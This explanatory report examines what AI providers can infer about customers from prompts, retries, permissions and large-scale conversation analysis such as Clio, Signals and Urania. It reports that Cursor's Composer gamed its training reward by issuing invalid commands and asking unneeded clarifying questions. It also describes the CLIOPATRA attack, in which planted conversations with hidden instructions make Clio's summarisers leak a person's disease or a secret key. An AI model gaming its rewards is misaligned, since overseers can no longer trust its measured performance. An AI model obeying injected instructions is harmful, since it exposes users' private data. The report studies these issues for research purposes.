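In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a company's situation. They gave research agents the internal documents of fictional companies and 1,001 chains of linked questions, most of which required both the documents and the web. A second model saw only the agent's web searches, in order, and tried to work out what the company was researching and what its documents contained. In one example, an agent searches twice for the growth in online traffic at a grocer called Lee's Market. Its next search is about a different subject but contains the figure 15%, so the second model can guess that the grocer's online traffic grew by 15%.

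Across six agents without special training, the observer recovered the research questions in 25–54% of runs and, without a hint about what to look for, correctly stated a private fact in 2–15%. After one agent was trained only to answer more questions, the observer recovered its research questions in 64% of runs, up from 51%, partly because the agent searched more. Training the agent to protect privacy as well lowered that rate to 24%, with almost the same success at the task. The privacy-trained agent named the company in 17% of its searches, down from 43%.

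These rates depend heavily on the observer. When Gurung and colleagues replaced the original observer model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the share of runs that exposed the research questions rose from 51% to 96% for the untrained agent, and from 19% to 76% for the privacy-trained one, which had been the safest under the original observer. Opus both made the guesses and judged them, so some of the increase may come from more generous marking.

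The researchers also designed the questions to cause leaks. They discarded questions whose web searches didn't need the private information, and they let the observer see one complete task with no other traffic mixed in. The rates therefore come from a stress test, and ordinary office use would probably leak less per task.

When a filter in this test deleted every name and figure it recognised from the searches of the agent trained only for performance, exposure of the agent's research questions fell from 64% to 14%. Removing names helped here, although rewriting failed in the re-identification study, because an attacker needs the name Lee's Market to reconstruct a question about it. Matching two conversations, as in the re-identification study, requires only that they resemble each other.

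*IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a different observer, the firm that runs an outside tool used by an AI agent. Agents often connect to such tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, and the firm sees which function the agent called, with what details, and what the tool returned. In a test on 1,043 synthetic conversations, models used this information to reconstruct the user's request, and three other models accepted the reconstruction in 73–86% of cases, depending on which model produced it. In one example, a recipe tool receives a user's blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar levels, so its operator can easily tell why the user wants a recipe.

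Both papers measure the question or request behind the traffic, which they call "intent". An AI provider usually has this already, because the customer sends it. The provider would still have to infer what the customer plans to do, for example whether a company asking about warehouse rents has decided to open a warehouse, and these experiments don't test that inference.

Two other studies come closer to that step for individuals. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) describes a model that condenses a day's activity, including searches on AOL, into short statements of what the user was exploring. Search logs don't record why anyone searched, so it is hard to tell when a plausible statement is wrong. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) had a model infer volunteers' goals and intentions, among other things, from up to 100 of each person's recent ChatGPT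 conversations. This kind of design could measure accuracy, since the volunteers can say what they intended. To check inferences about a company, a researcher would have to ask the people who make its decisions.

### Checking inferred plans against later events

Finance researchers have tested something similar with a different kind of request log. US public companies file their accounts in EDGAR, a database run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015) describes published records of who requested which filings. The SEC's position is a little like an AI provider's, except that it sees only which documents people want, not what they say about them. The SEC hides the last part of each network address, but researchers could still identify companies that owned the whole block of addresses.

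Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020), in *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment*, linked these requests to 579 companies and studied which rivals' filings each company downloaded between 2004 and 2015. Downloads rose before a merger or acquisition. A one standard deviation increase (a typical amount of variation) in a company's downloads about a rival was associated with more than 50% higher odds that the two would combine the following year.

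This is good evidence that requests can predict a corporate decision, but the prediction is weak. If a particular acquisition had a 0.1% chance of happening, a 50% increase in the odds would raise that to about 0.15%. An AI provider has the text of the questions, so it should be able to predict decisions better, but nobody has measured by how much.

Requests can also expose somebody else's plan. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020), Ryan Flugum, Choonsik Lee and Matthew Souther describe investors who seemed to know about activist campaigns in advance. An activist investor buys a stake in a company to force changes, and at the time had ten days to disclose the stake after it passed 5%. The researchers labeled an investment firm suspect if, in at least two campaigns by the same activist, it downloaded the target's filings during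 those ten days after ignoring the company for the previous 50. When a suspect was present, more of the target's shares changed hands before the disclosure, and returns in the ten days after it were 2.5–2.9 percentage points higher.

The activist had probably told the other investor. By analogy, an AI provider might learn of a takeover from the buyer's lawyers or lenders, even if the buyer never used its model. But the researchers started from campaigns they already knew about and searched backwards for suspicious downloads. To use the pattern as a warning, they would also need to count the bursts of interest that no campaign followed. Requiring two campaigns by the same activist rules out some coincidences but doesn't provide that count.

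A proper test of whether an AI provider can infer an organisation's plans would need dated internal evidence of those plans, such as board papers. Public announcements aren't enough, because they leave out abandoned plans. The test would also need comparison companies that researched the same subject without having such a plan. Researchers should give the model all the staff's requests from before a fixed date, not just the relevant ones, and have it assign a probability to each possible plan. They could then check whether about 30% of the plans it rated 30% likely were real. A group of companies could run this test on their own logs without giving a provider any new data.

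### How a provider's logs differ from public datasets

Pham and colleagues used only the text of users' messages, taken from versions of WildChat and SWE-Chat that already had detected personal information removed. A provider has the unredacted messages, the attachments and the model's answers, but it has to tell apart many more customers than the 25,357 in WildChat. OpenAI and Anthropic set 30-day limits on keeping most business prompts, which may leave them too little history to repeat the experiment with business customers. Consumer chats, which can be kept for years, are closer to what the researchers assumed.

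The datasets also treat each user as an individual, whereas a company account mixes many people's requests. That could make one plan harder to notice, or easier because the legal, property and finance teams all work on it at once. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

The re-identification rates apply only to finding out who sent a prompt, and none of these experiments gives an error rate for inferring what an organisation has decided to do.

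## What retries, edits and accepted suggestions reveal

Besides seeing what customers ask for in their prompts, a provider can tell from their reactions which answers they could use. For example, a programmer may ask for the same function five times, or accept a suggestion and delete it ten minutes later. Companies that make coding assistants collect this implicit feedback in bulk and train models on it, so there is more evidence about it than about most other usage patterns. Nearly all of that evidence comes from programming, where the provider's software often runs inside the editor and can log what happens to each suggestion.

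### How a reaction becomes a record

Many coding assistants show a suggestion in grey while the programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. Rejection is harder to define. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified version of the coding assistant Continue that reports a rejection if the user edits something else or does not press Tab within ten seconds. It therefore reports a rejection even when the programmer has only looked away to answer the phone.

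The software has to check accepted code later to find out whether it was useful. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes how the coding assistant GitHub Copilot did this. Copilot compared each accepted suggestion with the programmer's file after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes, and recorded whether the text was unchanged, mostly unchanged or neither.

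Chat users don't press a key to accept a response, as they do with Tab in code completion, so a person or a model has to classify their next message. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, counts four reactions as pushback: correcting the agent, rejecting its work (including refusing it a permission), interrupting it, and changing the approach because of what it did. A question that doubts the agent's choice also counts, but a request for an explanation does not, and a question like "Why did you use a list here?" could be either.

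Some systems also give certain signals more weight than others. *TRACE* (2026) gives full weight to a thumbs-down, a failed tool or an abruptly ended session, and less to rephrasing, repetition, frustrated language or a sudden change of topic. Giving full weight to an abrupt ending is questionable, because people also leave when they have what they need.

A provider can recognise a retry only if it can link that request to the first attempt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions. The company could follow whole sessions only in its own tool, Claude Code.

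### What the early Copilot studies found

Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub tested whether any of Copilot's records correlated with how useful programmers found it. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of usage data. Users accepted about 27% of suggestions. This acceptance rate predicted how productive people felt better than any other measure did, but the correlation was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation between people.

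Whether accepted code survived was a worse predictor of perceived productivity. On average, 64% of a user's accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes, and the ten-minute figure had no correlation with perceived productivity. The researchers think this is because a rough template can help as much as a finished line. A provider therefore can't infer that a customer is unhappy just because the customer rewrites half of the suggestions they accept.

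Acceptance also varied for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code. US users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The difference was mostly because different people were working at those times. Individuals accepted fewer suggestions when they worked outside their usual hours.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied what programmers were doing between logged events. They gave 21 programmers a short task with Copilot, then had each one watch a recording of the session and label every segment with one of 12 states, such as "writing new functionality" or "waiting for suggestion". This produced 3,137 labels. The programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion intending to check it later, and they later edited 53% of those suggestions, compared with 18% of the ones they had checked first. Copilot displayed accepted code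 with highlighting and pending suggestions in plain grey, so an acceptance can mean that the programmer wanted to see the code in colour.

Rejections were just as ambiguous. Programmers accepted only 11% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing an instruction for Copilot, but 81% of their 59 attempts at writing an instruction ended with an accepted suggestion. In a log, this would look like a run of failures followed by a success, even though the programmer had mostly just been typing.

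Mozannar and colleagues recommended counting accepted code that survives for a set time, such as ten minutes, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had found survival less informative than acceptance. The two results are compatible because survival is a better sign that the programmer kept the code, while acceptance is a better (though still weak) sign that the programmer felt helped.

### Training on accepted and rejected code

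Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has used these signals to train the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described the method in 2025. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 points when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is

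0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor released an updated model to users, collected their reactions and had data for the next round of training within two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. One customer's acceptance rate could rise for the same reason, because the model has become more selective.

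Here the provider infers intentions on a scale of seconds. This works partly because the provider finds out almost immediately whether each guess was right, which it wouldn't if it were guessing at a customer's business plan.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could train an updated model on user reactions about every five hours. In a test against the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The researchers call the training signal noisy and say they need large batches of data to see progress. One customer supplies far less data, so a provider's inferences from that customer's reactions alone should be much noisier.

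Composer also learned to exploit flaws in Cursor's scoring, which made its recorded performance look better than its actual work. Cursor discarded examples containing invalid commands, so Composer began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. At another point it asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems, but a provider studying a customer's logs from those weeks could have mistaken the model's habits for the customer's.

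Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to specific organisations. That would give it a product reason to analyse user reactions separately for each organisation, as someone studying an organisation's priorities would.

### Interruptions and permissions

Agents produce new kinds of feedback because users can interrupt them during minutes or hours of work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in about 46%, yet a model that rated each session's success out of 100 gave 87.5% of sessions a score of at least 50. Pushback seems to be a normal part of getting work done with an agent, so a provider that treated each correction as a failure would conclude that nearly all its customers were struggling.

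Developers' saved versions included 59% of the code that agents wrote in these sessions. The share was 65% when the agent wrote nearly all the code and 56% when human and agent shared the work. Developers who delegate nearly everything may get code that is closer to what they wanted, or they may check it less. The second explanation has some support, since their code introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as jointly written code.

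Permissions look like a more direct measure of trust. Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can let it proceed without asking. According to Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval prompts about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. New users probably check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, so interruptions can increase even as trust grows.

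Anthropic had its model classify why users interrupted an agent in 500,000 cases. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users in the last group had got what they wanted, although a log would show only that they stopped the agent.

A single approval is very weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cites a figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. One participant described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Since users approve almost every prompt, a refusal is more informative than another approval.

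Permission granted in advance is somewhat better evidence of trust, because someone had to change a setting. But that person may be trusting something other than the model. Some practitioners in the interview study relied on a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can do little damage. They also judged the same permission differently depending on the task and the files involved. In some tools, administrators set the rules, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes of Cursor, so the setting may reflect company policy rather than the user's opinion.

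### Whether follow-up messages show satisfaction

When customers use a chat, the provider infers what they wanted mostly from their follow-up messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or no feedback. In longer conversations, more than half of these messages contained feedback, and hardly any of it was positive. An automatic classifier based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were actual feedback.

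Praise can also be an unreliable signal. In one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues studied, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its rules, and users were praising it to encourage it to continue. Training one model on the content of complaints improved its performance on short test questions but worsened it on long, complex ones.

A newer model hasn't solved the problem. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, which is better evidence than an outsider's label. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such an answer. Each detector's score was the share of its flags that were correct, averaged over strict and loose thresholds, so random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% and the best detector about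 33%.

Changes of topic caused some of the errors. In one example, after an explanation of a search function, the user sent a line of code for displaying search results. The detector classified this as dissatisfaction, although the user had just moved on. *TRACE* also treats sudden topic changes as a sign that the user gave up, so it could make the same mistake.

Some detectors did much better when they also had the user's previous message. One that looked for unusual messages improved from 20% to 33%. For instance, when a user typed a full request and then just "SHORTER", it was easier to tell they were dissatisfied by reading both messages than by reading only the second. Saito and colleagues tested only one message back, but a provider with months of a customer's records could compare messages over a much longer period.

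Even a perfect detector of satisfaction wouldn't show whether customers achieved their goal. *GAUGE* (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations from a test in which AI agents do service tasks for simulated customers. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they judged satisfactory. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación et al., 2026) found a smaller gap among real users. It asked 26 students to submit ChatGPT conversations and note what they had wanted and whether they got it. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but 23% of the conversations had failed.

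Conversation length is easy to measure and somewhat useful for detecting failure. In the student data, 30% of conversations with follow-ups failed, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange, but most conversations with follow-ups did not fail. Length is also a poor training target. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that a chat model trained to get replies produced more controversial messages than any other version tested, possibly because provoking people keeps them talking.

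### One pattern with several explanations

Suppose the furniture retailer's programmers use a provider's coding tool. For three weeks, most of their retries are for code that splits an order between two warehouses. In the fourth week these retries stop, and the share of suggestions the programmers accept rises from 25% to 30%.

The rise in the acceptance rate could mean that the programmers solved the problem, or that they stopped using the tool for the hard task. Suppose that each week the tool had made 100 suggestions for the order-splitting code, of which the programmers accepted 10, and 300 for routine work, of which they accepted 90. The acceptance rate was then 100 out of 400, or 25%. If the retailer moves the order-splitting work to another provider, the rate rises to 90 out of 300, or 30%, even though the programmers accept ten fewer suggestions a week and the provider has lost business.

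The provider should therefore look first at the number of accepted suggestions as well as the acceptance rate. It then needs different data for each explanation.

| Explanation | Further data that would support it | Why it might still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers solved the problem | The same accounts write tests and new features that use the order-splitting code | A temporary fix looks the same at first |
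| The staff changed | Some accounts fall silent, new ones open, and permission settings return to their defaults | Several people may share an account |
| The work moved to another provider | Usage falls, and finished order-splitting code that the tool never suggested appears in later requests | A programmer may have written it by hand |
| The retailer dropped the feature | The unfinished code disappears from the project | The team may have chosen a different design |
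| The provider changed its model or editor | Other customers' acceptance rates rise in the same week | The retailer may have solved the problem that week too |

The provider should first compare the retailer's usage with that of other customers, because this is the easiest check. Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a new programmer might solve the problem with a rival's model. If the provider only wants to improve its product, it can ask the retailer what happened, but if it wanted to learn the retailer's plans discreetly, asking would reveal its interest.

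### From difficulties to plans

In the retailer's case, the provider can be fairly sure that its tool did badly at order splitting for three weeks. It can also reasonably conclude that the retailer cared about the feature, because the retailer's staff kept trying, though an agent stuck in a loop would produce many of the same retries. Permission settings would give the provider a rough idea of how far the retailer trusts the agent, at least for this kind of work.

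None of this establishes that the retailer is about to open a second warehouse. Its programmers would make the same retries if it already had two, if they were treating each shop as a warehouse so that it could ship some orders from shops, or if it were preparing to merge its stock with that of a company it planned to buy.

A provider can learn more from what a user says in a reaction than from the fact that they reacted. If an employee corrects the agent with "use złoty, not euros", the correction shows that the first answer was wrong, and the mention of złoty suggests a connection to Poland. The 32% of interruptions in which users supplied context or corrections are a source of similar details missing from the original prompt. Agents also ask for such details. When Claude Code paused on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The provider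 would learn more about the retailer's plans from an answer such as "the second, because we'll have three sites by June" than from months of acceptance rates.

Even detailed records of an agent's actions do not always reveal its purpose. Anthropic could see that agents built by its customers were ordering financial trades, but it could not determine whether the trades took place. It also found agents that appeared to be stealing data, but believes many were security tests.

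## How providers analyse millions of conversations

Retries and edits show how a user reacted to one answer, but to learn what its users as a whole are doing, a provider has to analyse their conversations. Several large providers now use models for this, because there are far too many conversations for staff to read. They publish the results as research on whole populations and mostly leave out business customers. Much the same method could sort one customer's requests, so it matters how these systems work and what keeps providers from using them on individual customers.

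### How Clio turns conversations into topics

The best-documented system is Anthropic's. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described it under the name Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", and the company now calls it Anthropic Insights. Suppose an employee of the furniture retailer uses a personal Claude account to compare warehouse rents near Poznań. If that conversation is in the sample, Clio handles it in five steps:

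1. A small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details, so it might write "compare rents for industrial property abroad".
2. An embedding model turns that answer into a list of numbers, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into groups, or clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the clusters settle. For a large sample, k can be several thousand.
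3. Clio drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads some of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private details.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad subject such as writing to a narrow one such as dark comedies. In research use, analysts see only the summaries, not the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues count facts about specific organisations as private, and give a business with 15 staff as an example. The retailer's name should therefore disappear in the first step, and its interest in Poland should remain only as part of a cluster about foreign property.

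To test accuracy, the researchers invented 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second invented set, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Human reviewers checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% accurate. The summaries' main fault was leaving out some subjects when a long conversation covered several.

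The analysis is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the first step. At that rate, a provider could have a model describe 2,000 conversations from one customer for about a dollar. The estimate assumes short conversations, and an agent's working session could cost many times more, but the cost is still unlikely to stop a provider.

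### The network of spam accounts

In September 2024, Clio found a large cluster of similarly structured prompts from many different accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a blog post about the system, no single conversation broke the company's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues add that because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it found some abuse that a search for repeated wording would have missed.

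The provider inferred a purpose here that no single request revealed. This was much easier because the accounts sent similar requests on a large scale and staff could examine the accounts before deciding anything. A company preparing a takeover has no reason to send hundreds of similar requests from different accounts, so its purpose would be harder to infer. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can infer topics but cannot definitively determine why a user made a request.

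### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups choose the questions: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group received cluster summaries and tallies from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude chat app, and METR studied the coding tool Claude Code. The samples came from people on Free, Pro and Max plans, not from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so they could have included an employee's personal account but not the retailer's company account.

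The Stanford researchers found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. If company accounts are similar, a provider's logs contain many of the decisions a competitor would most like to know about.

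In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, and may arise because cheerful users get warmer replies. METR compared actual completion times for coding tasks with Claude's estimates of how long the tasks would have taken without AI. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save more time. This depends on the estimates being accurate, so METR checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two correlated.

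The researchers were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked. The company could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information and details that would help people break its rules. Its staff removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, not counting one Oxford question whose results they withheld completely. But Anthropic picked groups it already knew and trusted, so the pilot doesn't show how it would treat a hostile researcher.

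### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Anthropic withheld the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading clusters. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's researchers rewrite their questions many times over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. The groups instead tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations anyone can read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's.

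The summaries also tend to make things sound worse than they are. The instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. Anthropic warns that ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations in the chat app cover several topics.

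The 2024 accuracy figures apply to questions about a conversation's topic. The original study did not validate questions about users' emotions or the model's behaviour, and a question about a customer's plans would be even harder. Staff who saw only the summaries could not tell which answers were guesses.

### The outside privacy audit

Anthropic gave the pilot's results to a team at Imperial College London before publishing them. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users or break Anthropic's privacy standard, but couldn't do either. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the summary contained phrases distinctive of that software. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

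A company would be more worried about a summary that described its internal software. Anthropic thinks such a summary is very unlikely, because many unrelated users would have to use the same internal tool, and because the studies excluded business accounts. The second reason would not apply if a provider studied business customers in the same way. The audit tested only what an outsider could learn from the published results, so it does not show what Anthropic's staff can find out.

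### OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. OpenAI's models sorted messages into fixed categories, whereas Clio derives its topics from the data. Fixed categories make it easier to compare one month with another, but a use that nobody anticipated ends up under "other". Gizmodo reported that the work-related share of use fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, and that writing made up 40% of work messages. ChatGPT was growing quickly, so the number of work messages may have risen even as their share fell.

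The two approaches overlap when researchers study jobs. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) lists large studies by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that all used models to match conversations to O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and the work they involve.

OpenAI has since turned its study into a regular publication called Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It again leaves out organisations' accounts, so OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business use. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or complete a task at work as outside work.

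In the first version of Signals, OpenAI analysed 100,000 messages a month and added noise to the totals. The noise gave each message differential privacy, the mathematical limit on what an output can reveal. With an epsilon of 2, the published figures can change an observer's odds about any one message by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a very small tolerance.

OpenAI's documentation describes "asking", "doing" and "expressing" as labels for a user's intent, but these labels show only the kind of request, not the user's plan behind it.

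OpenAI also publishes Enterprise Signals, which tracks the use of AI across industries and business functions. The company therefore studies organisations' usage too, at least in aggregate.

### Extracting one person's secret from a summary

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions and on each person being hidden in a large cluster. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat both protections. They built a local copy of Clio and invented 100 conversations in which people described medical problems. In each run, they mixed one of these with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out which disease the conversation mentioned.

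The attacker submits a batch of conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio is likely to put them all in the same cluster. The planted conversations bring the cluster up to the minimum size Clio requires, and they contain hidden instructions that lead Clio's models to include the target's disease in the summary. The minimum size is meant to hide each person among many others, but it doesn't protect the target here because the attacker wrote almost all the other conversations.

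When the copy ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight Chinese models, the attack extracted the disease in up to 65% of cases, and almost every disease it named was correct. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker got an answer in 17% of cases, and every answer was correct. A model that guessed the disease from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time, but an attacker relying on those guesses wouldn't know which ones to believe.

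Larger samples gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack on the Claude copy succeeded in 26% of cases with 1,000 other conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The planted conversations were less likely to end up in the target's cluster in larger samples. Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 conversations per study, so the 2% figure is closer to real use than the 65% figure.

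Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the researchers had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them its best privacy rating, on the grounds that they contained no names or locations and that age and gender are common information. The checker judged each detail separately, which is the mistake that the mosaic theory describes.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack on invented requests to build an app for a named company. An attacker who knew the company and the type of app recovered a secret access key in 56 of 100 cases. The requests told the model to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made it easier to extract. Still, the result suggests that the weakness could expose company secrets as well as medical ones.

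### Anthropic's reply and the researchers' answer

The researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. In its August 2026 account of the pilot, Anthropic explained why it considers planted conversations impractical. An outsider wouldn't know when Anthropic would draw its sample or what questions the sample would be used to answer. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, end up in the right cluster and get past human reviewers.

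Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this defence, because an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could use knowledge of the study's design to plant conversations. They also point to reports that malicious actors already send very large numbers of conversations to Claude. They think better filters won't be enough without a formal guarantee.

Random sampling is the best part of Anthropic's defence. If a study includes one conversation in 1,000, there is a 99.9% chance that the target's conversation isn't in it, however many others the attacker plants. An attacker after one particular person would nearly always fail, but one who targeted thousands might succeed with a few, and those people would be harmed. The researchers also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. The company considered an outsider who plants conversations and a researcher who designs a study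 with bad intentions, but did not discuss what the two could do together.

### Urania's guarantee and its cost

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that relies on differential privacy instead of instructions to a model. Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both *Urania* and *CLIOPATRA*, so the criticism of Clio comes partly from someone who worked on an alternative.

Like Clio, Urania summarises each conversation and turns the summary into numbers. It adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and when it counts each cluster's members. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the cluster's summary from the most frequent keywords alone. Because this model isn't given any conversations, instructions hidden in them can't make it repeat one. The retailer's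 request might add one to the counts for "property" and "prices", but "Poznań" could not appear unless it were on the list.

The noise makes the results less complete. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of conversations and measured how many of the topics it retained from those that a simplified version of Clio found. The combined epsilon below is the sum of the epsilons for clustering, the two kinds of counting and keyword selection.

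| Setting | Combined epsilon | Largest permitted change in an observer's odds | Topics retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | About 24 million times | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | About 1.2 million times | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | About 3,000 times | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | About 150 times | 8% |

Even the strictest setting gives a weak formal guarantee, and it loses nearly all the topics. The number of clusters falls from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest. Between the two loosest settings, Urania lost only 11% of its clusters but 36% of the topics it had retained. The researchers suspect that the noise removes certain kinds of conversation entirely, though they couldn't tell which. Rare topics seem most likely to disappear, which would protect a customer with an unusual project but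 also hide new kinds of misuse from a provider looking for them.

A model acting as judge preferred Urania's summaries to the ordinary ones in 62–70% of comparisons, but both kinds scored below 1.4 out of 5 on average when the judge rated them separately.

Urania reduced the success of the *CLIOPATRA* attack. With Claude models, 48% of the diseases the attacker named were correct at an epsilon of 25 and 65% at an epsilon of 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Both epsilons are too high for the formal guarantee to offer much protection, but the noise sometimes put the wrong disease in a summary, so the attacker could no longer trust the result.

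The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time. A customer with 50 conversations in the data has much weaker protection, because the epsilons add up. Liu and colleagues leave the protection of whole users as an open problem. A company whose plan is spread over months of requests would need that kind of protection.

Google has since used Urania on its own customers' data with a far stricter privacy limit. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. The combined epsilon was at most 0.04, so the published results can change an observer's odds about any one conversation by only about 4%. Random sampling helped achieve this, because an observer can't be sure that a particular conversation was in the study. The researchers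 still obtained 831 clusters, on subjects such as floor plans and restaurant menus. Protecting privacy therefore seems to make the results less useful by a smaller amount when there are millions of conversations, although we can't tell from the surviving clusters how many topics the noise removed.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues asked whether Gemini recognised the brand in a marketing image. Where the model could tell, most of the brands were unfamiliar, and the researchers suggest that some users were preparing new ventures. This statistic describes a large population and doesn't reveal any individual user's plans. But if Google asked the same question about a single account, the answer might show that a particular company was about to launch a brand.

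### From a population to one customer

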